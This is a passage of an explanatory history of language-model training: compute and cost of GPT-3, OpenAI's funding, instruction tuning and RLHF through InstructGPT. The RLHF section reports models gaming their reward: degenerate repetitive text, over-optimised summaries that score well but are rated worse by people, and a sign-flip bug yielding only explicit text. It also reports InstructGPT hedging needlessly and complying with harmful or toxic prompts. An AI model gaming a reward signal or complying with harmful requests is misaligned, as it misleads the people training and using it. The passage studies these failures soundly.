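Each layer needs four such exchanges, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, with each copy of the model spread over eight GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76 percent of the speed of one working alone. But the method depends on the very fast connections inside a server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used the Nvidia software to spread a model of 40 billion parameters over two servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5 percent of their peak speed.

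Pipeline parallelism needs less communication because it divides the model between layers. With eight groups of GPUs, the first could hold GPT-3's layers 1 to 12, the second layers 13 to 24, and so on. To keep all the groups busy, the program cuts each batch into m smaller pieces and sends them through one after another. The later groups still wait at the start and the earlier ones at the end. With p groups, the waiting adds this fraction to the ideal computing time:

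(p − 1) / m

With eight groups, the run takes 88 percent longer than ideal if there are eight pieces, but only 11 percent longer if there are 64.

Microsoft's ZeRO removes the duplicate storage in data parallelism. Normally, each of 64 GPUs would store the same 16 bytes per parameter. With ZeRO, each stores 1/64 of this data and gets the rest from the other GPUs when needed, which increases communication by 50 percent. A 7.5-billion-parameter model then takes under 2 GB of memory per GPU instead of 120 GB. The version Microsoft had running by May 2020 did not yet divide the 16-bit parameters themselves, but together with tensor parallelism it could efficiently handle 170 billion parameters.

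| Tool | First published | Relative to the GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | 2017 | Before GPT-2 |
| GPipe (pipeline) and Mesh-TensorFlow (tensor), both from Google | 2018 | Before GPT-2 |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 7 months after GPT-2, 8 months before GPT-3 |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | 8 months after GPT-2, 7 months before GPT-3 |
| Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism in one system, from Nvidia | April 2021 | 11 months after GPT-3 |

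According to Shoeybi and colleagues, Google's 2018 tools required developers to rewrite their models and rely on special compilers that were still unfinished. Megatron-LM needed only a few extra operations in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Brown and colleagues divided GPT-3 both within matrices and between layers, but they do not name the software in describing the training, so OpenAI may have written its own.

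The last row of the table refers to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers spread each copy of a GPT-3-sized model over 96 GPUs and ran 16 copies side by side. From the measured speed, they estimated that 1,536 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs could train GPT-3 in 23 days. With ZeRO alone, the same GPUs would have needed 74 days. Good software could thus reduce the number of chips a laboratory needed by two thirds, but OpenAI had to train GPT-3 before anyone had published this combination of methods.

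### V100, A100 and TPU v3

Google designs its own chips for neural networks, called TPUs. The table compares the third generation with Nvidia's two main chips of the period. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and peak speed assumes the chip never has to wait for data.

| | V100 | TPU v3 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2018 (32 GB version) | 2018 | May 2020 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 40 GB, later 80 GB |
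| Peak speed, 16-bit | 125 | 123 | 312 |
| Speed in training a large language model | 24.6 (GPT-3) | 42.3 (Meena, a Google chatbot) | About 105 (GPT-3, estimate) |
| Price | $11,458 in 2018 | Not for sale | $15,000 in 2020 |

The V100 and TPU v3 speeds come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). The A100 figure follows from another estimate by Narayanan and colleagues, that training GPT-3 on 1,024 chips would take 34 days.

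The V100 and the TPU v3 had about the same rated peak speed. In training, the TPU ran at about a third of its peak and the V100, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, at a fifth. Most of the people who made this comparison worked at Google, and the two chips were training different models. Rajbhandari and colleagues got a higher speed from the V100, more than 38 trillion operations per second per chip, with a model of 100 billion parameters, so OpenAI's software probably caused some of the gap. The A100 was about four times as fast as the V100 had been for GPT-3, but it came out in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, too late to train the model.

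### What the GPT-3 run cost

The number of chip-hours follows from the training compute and the measured speed:

3.14 × 10²³ / (24.6 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 3.55 million V100-hours

This takes 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s. Patterson and colleagues took the 10,000 figure from an Nvidia press release, while Brown and colleagues say only that they used part of a Microsoft cluster. The number of chips makes little difference to the cost, since 1,000 chips running for 148 days use the same number of chip-hours.

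An hour has one price for the owner of a chip and another for someone who rents it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate the owner's cost as the value that the hardware loses during training. Their method, applied to GPT-3, goes as follows:

1. A V100 cost $11,458. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.69 and the network between servers by 1.23, which makes about $23,800 per chip.
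2. Hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips come out. By March 2020, some 1.7 years after the first deliveries, $13,700 was left.
3. At that point each chip was losing about $4,400 a year, or 50 cents an hour.
4. For 3.55 million hours, that comes to $1.8 million.

Electricity adds little to the cost. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $90,000 at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the V100s at an assumed $1.50 an hour each would have cost $5.3 million.

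Published figures vary partly because they rest on different assumptions. *Carbontracker* (2020) puts the run at about 310 V100s for 90 days, less than a fifth of the chip-hours above, because it assumes the chips always ran at peak speed. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) pairs the common estimate of $4.6 million with 34 days on 1,024 A100s, which works out to $5.50 per chip-hour. The same sum spread over the V100-hours comes to $1.30 an hour, a more plausible rent for a large customer, so the article has probably combined two separate estimates.

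These figures cover only the final run. The seven smaller GPT-3 models took 14 percent as much compute as the large one, and OpenAI must also have used compute on experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a middle estimate of 2.2. They put GPT-3's hardware cost at about $4 million. In the four projects they studied, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, and staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent. If GPT-3 was typical, it cost between $6 million and $9 million in total.

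| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run, for the owner of the chips | $1.9 million |
| Final run, common published estimate | $4.6 million |
| Final run, at $1.50 per V100-hour | $5.3 million |
| Hardware for the final run, experiments and failed runs | $4 million |
| Hardware, energy and staff for the whole project | $6–9 million |

Cottier and colleagues consider their hardware estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four. Even so, every figure in the table is tiny compared with the price of the machine. At $23,800 per chip, including servers and network, 10,000 V100s cost about $240 million. Few laboratories had access to such a cluster, but those that did could afford to train GPT-3.

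### How OpenAI got the money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Elon Musk, one of its founders, testified that he gave about $38 million (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He was suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the organisation's charitable purpose. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial made public many emails about how OpenAI sought capital.

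OpenAI's first large requests for computing were for a program that played the video game Dota 2, not for language models. In 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million for this work. In August 2017 the program beat a professional player, and Altman asked for more. He wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that playing in teams of five would take "something like $300MM at Azure list prices" (quoted in the Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*). Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business.

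Jason Zander, an executive vice president at Microsoft, reported that the company's AI team saw no value in working with OpenAI and that its researchers considered their own work more advanced. Microsoft calculated that it could lose about $150 million over several years. 24sata's *Otkriveni mailovi iz 2018*, a Croatian news report on the trial, gives these details. In January 2018 Altman tried again, offering to license OpenAI's game-playing technology to the Xbox division for $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits, which was more than Xbox could approve.

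In an email to about 15 executives, Nadella asked for their views and admitted that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. 24sata dates the email to January 2018, and The Indian Express dates it to 2017. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that he complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The executives wanted to stay in touch mainly because they feared OpenAI would go to Amazon, the leading cloud company.

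These executives wrote before GPT-1 existed. They were asked to pay for a program that played video games, and their doubts about what Microsoft would get for the money were reasonable.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In an email that December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind at zero without a drastic change, and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (trial exhibit, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*). Altman replied that he had a credible path to enough capital.

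In 2019 OpenAI set up a new kind of company, a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their profit and passed anything above the limit to the nonprofit. When Musk complained about this in October 2022, Altman answered that OpenAI "saw no alternative, given the amount of capital we needed". Altman had an interest in saying so to an angry donor. But Musk had called for much larger sums four years earlier, so both men agreed at the time that donations would not be enough.

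Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In May 2020 it announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, and the GPT-3 paper appeared later that month. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That total includes a deal reportedly worth $10 billion from January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it overstates the money OpenAI had to build ChatGPT. The $92 billion target comes from planning documents that also date from early 2023, so it isn't evidence of what Microsoft expected in 2019.

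### Google's unused advantage

Google needed no outside investor to train large models. In December 2019 it trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 30 days. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this took 1.12 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of GPT-3's total, though Meena had only about 1/67 as many parameters. At the same speed, those chips could have performed GPT-3's training operations in 84 days.

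Google had much of the software too. It had developed GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, and had used Mesh-TensorFlow to train the 11-billion-parameter T5. Energy was no obstacle either, since training GPT-3 took about 0.01 percent as much electricity as Google used in 2019.

Google and DeepMind later used far more chips to train single models. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 4,096 TPU v3 chips for Gopher and 6,144 TPU v4 chips for Google's 2022 model PaLM. Gopher used the same type of chip as Meena, so Google did not have to wait for better hardware to train a model at Gopher's scale.

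### The limit in 2018, 2020 and 2022

In 2018 the V100 was already on the market and the TPU v3 was in Google's data centres, and any large technology company could have afforded a GPT-3-sized run. The software for dividing a model across chips was unfinished, but a good engineering team could probably have finished it in months, given how little Shoeybi and colleagues had to change in 2019. Willingness to pay was the tighter limit. GPT-2 had not yet given anyone a reason to spend millions on a much larger language model, and OpenAI wanted to spend more on computing but could not get even $50 million in credits from Microsoft.

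By 2020 OpenAI had the software, the cluster and the money, but not enough chip time. It did not retrain GPT-3 on data with the test questions removed, although a run cost only a few million dollars and Microsoft had invested a billion the year before. The lack of chip time also ruled out much larger models. Rajbhandari and colleagues could in theory fit a trillion parameters into the memory of about 1,000 V100s, but expected training to take more than a year. Google, which had trained Meena with a third of GPT-3's compute, was still limited by its willingness to use more.

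In 2022 a large company could get the hardware, training software and money needed to train a model like GPT-3. Meta trained OPT-175B, which copied GPT-3's design. According to the training log, the final run took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or just under $2 million. The developers estimated that the whole project cost roughly twice that.

Running such a model for the public also took a lot of hardware. One copy of GPT-3 needs at least five A100s with 80 GB each just to hold its parameters, and a popular chatbot needs many copies at once. Nvidia estimated in 2019 that 80 to 90 percent of machine learning computation went into running trained models. By 2022, a company with a GPT-3-sized model had more reason to worry about the cost of serving users than the cost of training.

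## Training models to follow instructions

In January 2022, OpenAI showed a weakness of GPT-3 with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," instead of giving an explanation. A Linköping University lecture reproduces the result.

Like any base model, GPT-3 continued the text it was given. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants. This difference was also a commercial problem because, according to Fortune (2022), the service that gave customers access to GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product.

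Google's base models behaved the same way. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues asked a 137-billion-parameter model to translate "The dog runs." into French. It wrote "The dog runs after the cat".

Developers could get around this by writing a prompt for which the answer was the natural continuation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as coaxing the model with "carefully engineered text prompts". The table shows three real layouts for asking whether one sentence follows from another, filled in with invented sentences.

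| Style | Prompt |
|---|---|
| T5 | cb hypothesis: Ann owned a car. premise: Ann sold her car. |
| GPT-3 | Ann sold her car. question: Ann owned a car. true, false, or neither? answer: |
| Instruction | Premise: Ann sold her car. Hypothesis: Ann owned a car. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

The T5 prompt starts with the name of a dataset, so it works only after fine-tuning on that dataset. The GPT-3 prompt is written like a test with the answers filled in. Only the last prompt resembles a question to another person.

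Small changes in a prompt's wording could lower GPT-3's accuracy. On RTE, a yes-or-no test of whether one sentence follows from another, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 scored 63.5 percent with no examples in the prompt. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 with the same prompt and got 58.8 percent. With nine other wordings, the median was 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

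### One format for many tasks

The research that led to instruction tuning began with attempts to train one network to do many tasks. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) converted ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and database queries, into questions about a text. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" and the text was the English sentence. Other researchers had proposed in 2016 treating language tasks as question answering, but McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained one network on a much wider range of tasks.

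The network combined LSTM layers with attention and could copy words from the question or the text. Each task was scored from 0 to 100. Ten separate networks, one for each task, scored 586 points in total, and a single network trained on all ten tasks scored 572. Although the totals were close, the shared network scored much lower on translation (13.7, down from 25.5) and much higher on extracting facts from text (34.7, up from 15.6).

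The shared network also classified Amazon reviews correctly 82 percent of the time without training on them. It still did well when McCann and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry". But it had already learned to classify film reviews, so the task was not new to it. It also was not built on a pretrained language model.

T5 supplied that in October 2019, along with a simpler format in which every task takes text as input and gives text as output. In May 2020, *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) used this format to train one pretrained model on four kinds of question, including multiple choice and questions answered by a phrase from a passage. The model did as well as eight others, each specialised in one dataset, and it could handle new datasets if the questions were of a familiar kind.

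Research moved to unfamiliar tasks in April 2021, when *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset called Natural Instructions. People who build language datasets often pay crowd workers to write examples by following detailed instructions. Mishra and colleagues turned the instructions for nine datasets into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question or a wrong answer. They fine-tuned BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on some of the tasks, with an instruction and a few examples in each prompt. The model then did better on tasks it had not trained on.

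Mishra and colleagues believed they were the first to show that instructions help a model generalise to other tasks. In the same month, another group fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 43 tasks phrased as yes-or-no questions and tested it on unseen tasks.

### From datasets to templates

Google's FLAN (September 2021) and T0 (October 2021) applied this idea to larger models and many more datasets. T0 came from BigScience, an open research project with 600 participants. Both teams saved themselves the work of writing new training examples by putting existing datasets into templates. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as this one from T0:

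```
If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?
```

A program fills the gaps in a template with each example from the dataset and converts the example's label into an answer, here "yes", "maybe" or "no". A dataset with 100,000 labelled pairs becomes 100,000 instructions with answers. Some templates reverse the task. For a dataset of film reviews, the FLAN team also wrote templates that ask the model to write a review.

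| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Decoder-only, 137 billion parameters | T5 (encoder-decoder), 11 billion parameters |
| Datasets, for training and testing | 62, in 12 groups | 62, in 12 groups |
| Templates per dataset | 10 | 8 on average |
| Unseen tasks | One group at a time, with a new model for each | Four groups at once, with one model |
| Fine-tuning time | 60 hours on 128 TPU v3 cores | 27 hours on 512 TPU v3 cores |

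To test the models on unseen tasks, both teams kept whole groups of datasets out of training. Before testing FLAN on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), Wei and colleagues removed every entailment dataset from its training data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. This is a much harder test than the one in 2018, when the network had been trained on other reviews.

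The fine-tuning was cheap. FLAN's 30,000 training steps of 8,192 tokens come to about 246 million tokens, so by the 6ND rule

6 × (1.37 × 10¹¹) × (2.46 × 10⁸) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/1,500 of GPT-3's training compute.

### Results on unseen tasks

The table compares FLAN with its base model, which Wei and colleagues tested with GPT-3-style prompts. The middle column gives the base model's score with five or ten examples in the prompt.

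| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, BLEU | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA), percent | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), percent | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Entailment (ANLI, second round), percent | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

In the first three rows, FLAN did about as well from an instruction alone as the base model did with examples. The base model could already translate and answer trivia questions, and tuning mostly let people use these abilities without giving examples. On entailment, examples did not help the base model at all, but tuning added 4 points in the second round of ANLI and about 8 in the other two, so it also made the model better at the task itself.

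The instructions in FLAN's training data improved its results on unseen tasks. FLAN averaged 55.2 on four groups of these tasks. The same base model averaged 37.3 when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on bare inputs and outputs, and about 47 when they put only the task and dataset names before each input. Training on more groups of tasks also helped, and the gains had not levelled off at seven groups.

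Tuning did little for tasks that already consist of continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. On ReCoRD, where the model has to fill in a missing name, FLAN scored 67.8 percent, while the base model scored 87.6 percent when given one example.

FLAN outperformed GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt. T0, with about 1/16 as many parameters as GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets.

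### How large the model had to be

Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning with models of five sizes. The tuning improved results on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made them worse for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

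This does not seem to hold for every model. T0 had only 11 billion parameters, and Sanh and colleagues also saw gains with 3 billion, so instruction tuning might have worked much earlier than GPT-3 in May 2020. The scores below are medians over several prompts, in percent.

| Unseen task | Guessing | T5, 11 billion, before tuning | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
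| Choosing the end of a story (Story Cloze) | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Entailment (ANLI, second round) | 33 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

The smaller T0 improved a great deal on two of these tasks but still did no better than chance on the other three. Size clearly mattered, but there was no sharp threshold between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

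Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. T5 is an encoder-decoder that had learned by filling in missing text, and T0's prompts were more varied. One prompt, for example, is written as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two questions. The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues tested a GPT-style model with fewer than 8 billion parameters in 2022, and it still improved after similar fine-tuning. The prompts and other training details probably account for part of the difference.

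The T0 results move the earliest plausible date for instruction tuning back to late 2019. T5 was available that October, two years before T0, and most of the remaining work was writing templates. T0's base model also needed extra training on next-token prediction before fine-tuning, but on only a tenth as many tokens as T5's original training. Fine-tuning took less than 3 percent of the chip time needed to train T5. A weaker version might have worked even earlier, since BART was only slightly larger than GPT-1.

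So a shortage of computing power does not explain the two-year gap between T5 and T0. Researchers had little evidence that instructions were worth trying. A 2020 study found that GPT-2 did poorly even on simple instructions, such as finding a particular word in a sentence, but nobody had fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

### Ideas, datasets and larger models

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Google created Flan-PaLM by extending FLAN's method to many more tasks and to PaLM, a much larger model. The table sorts the steps by their main contribution, though most had more than one.

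| Step | Date | Main contribution | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Language Decathlon | June 2018 | One network for ten different tasks, each phrased as a question | New idea |
| T5's text format | October 2019 | The same format for every task, with a large pretrained model | Larger model |
| UnifiedQA | May 2020 | Several kinds of question combined in one training set | New dataset |
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | Training on written instructions and testing on unseen tasks | New idea and new dataset |
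| FLAN | September 2021 | The same idea with about 1,000 times as many parameters | Larger model |
| T0 | October 2021 | A large collection of varied prompts | New dataset |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | FLAN's method with a larger model and more tasks | Larger model |

The two new ideas needed little computing power, while the most impressive results came from applying them to large pretrained models.

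### Short answers

A model could do well on these tests and still be a poor assistant. Most of the datasets call for a label, a name or a short phrase. Of T0's twelve groups, only summarisation and turning data into text regularly require full sentences. T0 wrote no text on the 11 main test datasets, because Sanh and colleagues scored it the way GPT-3 was scored on multiple-choice tasks.

When a version of T0 did write its own answers, they could be very short. It answered "yes" to both "Is the earth flat?" and "Do vaccines cause autism?" Both answers are wrong, and neither includes an explanation that a reader could check. FLAN could write a story about a carrot, but the researchers forced a minimum length and picked the most probable of sixteen attempts. When they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

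The moon-landing prompt is different because it calls for several sentences that a child can follow, and it has no single correct answer. Requests to draft a letter or plan a trip are similar. Such requests are rare in academic datasets, probably because a program can't easily mark the answers. Wei and colleagues hoped that instruction tuning would make large models easier for non-technical people to use, but their benchmarks could not measure whether such people would like the results.

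OpenAI had a better source of realistic tasks because its customers were already sending requests to GPT-3. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took some of these requests, added others that paid labellers had written, and had people write and rank answers to them (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

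## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI's practice of training models on people's choices goes back to June 2017, a year before GPT-1. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters to get more of it. This works well when someone can write the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed goals that people recognise when they see them but can't easily write as a formula, such as scrambling an egg.

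A program may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore had people judge less than 1 percent of what the program did. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and this model supplied the rewards as the program practised.

A person watched two clips of one to two seconds and picked the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

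On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward formula. With 5,500 comparisons per game, results on seven Atari games were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

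The program also needed new comparisons throughout its training. In one test, when the researchers simulated the comparisons and supplied them all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended.

The idea of training programs on human feedback dates back to at least 2009. Christiano and colleagues followed the approach of a 2012 system and described their main contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks. One Atari run cost only about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

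### How a reward model learns from a choice

The reward model gives each clip, or later each piece of text, a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Once a person has chosen, the loss has the same form as in next-token prediction, with the person's choice in place of the next token:

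loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one summary 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 percent of people would choose the first.

| The person chooses | Probability the model gave this choice | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary with score 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The summary with score 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

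The last column shows how strongly training pushes the two scores apart in the first case and towards each other in the second. A surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

### First attempts with language models

The method reached language models in September 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The first task was to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each passage, labellers chose the best of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 such choices per style to the original for 88 percent of passages in the cheerful style and 86 percent in the descriptive one.

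A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, and a language model that chases high scores soon moves away from such text. In one experiment, a model that the researchers had tuned only to sound positive wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

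Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The starting model gives this answer probability ρ(y|x), and the tuned model gives it probability π(y|x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If tuning makes each token in a 20-token answer twice as likely as before, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one is 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1.39, so this answer's score of 3 becomes a reward of 1.61. An answer with a score of only 2 that is as likely as before has no penalty, so it gets a higher reward of 2.

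Summarisation went less well, because the model mostly learned to copy. After training on 60,000 judgements, it lifted whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

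Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But they had wanted the model to summarize the text rather than copy from it. They told labellers to mark down false statements but did not mention copying, which a labeller can check for very quickly. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options about 60 percent of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

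A programming error showed how much the result depends on the reward. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text but was trained towards the lowest score. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

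### Better labels and larger models

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to Reddit summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had collected judgements continuously while the model trained, which made bad labels hard to catch in time. The new team sent labellers large batches of comparisons between two summaries, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room, and regularly told them how they were doing. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

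The copying problem largely disappeared with 64,832 comparisons and models built like GPT-3. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with human feedback to the Reddit users' own in 61 percent of cases. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned only on the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries written by the models tuned with human feedback. Length explained about a third of the gap for the largest of these models, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

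Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing a model too strongly for the reward. At first, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker, predicted quality kept rising while people's ratings fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The penalty is therefore needed even when the labels are good.

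The work took more labour and computing than fine-tuning usually did. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) applied human feedback to a harder task, answering open questions with the help of a search engine. GPT-3 could search, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing this and 21,500 comparisons between answers. People preferred the best version's answers over those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. With the references removed, they preferred its answers over the most popular ones on Reddit 69 percent of the time.

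### InstructGPT in three stages

Each of these models did one kind of task, while InstructGPT was meant to handle whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that nearly 46 percent of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, 11 percent for ideas, and less than 4 percent for classification.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a labelling company. It chose them with a test of how well they could recognise and respond to sensitive prompts. Training then went in three stages:

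1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts. With about 13,000 prompts in this set, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Four ranked answers give 6 pairs to compare and nine give 36, so one ranking yields many comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these with the loss given above. It had 6 billion parameters, because training with 175 billion could be unstable.
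3. The model from the first stage answered 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning trained it to raise its scores from the reward model. The reward again included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The third stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network estimates the expected score. PPO makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower, but it limits how far the probabilities can move in one round.

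Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, but that doesn't mean it had more factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 model of its own size.

The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models of 175 billion parameters.

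| Compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after the first stage only | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 data | 79% |

The last two rows show how much the choice of training tasks mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from one of the academic collections, and both did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 prompts like those customers send. The test favoured InstructGPT, since its prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training data. But OpenAI excluded the test customers' prompts from the training set, and labellers who had written none of the training data showed similar preferences.

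InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories, probably because few prompts in its training data contained false premises. It also followed instructions it shouldn't have, and when a prompt called for toxic text, its answer was more toxic than GPT-3's.

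### Lost benchmark points and low costs

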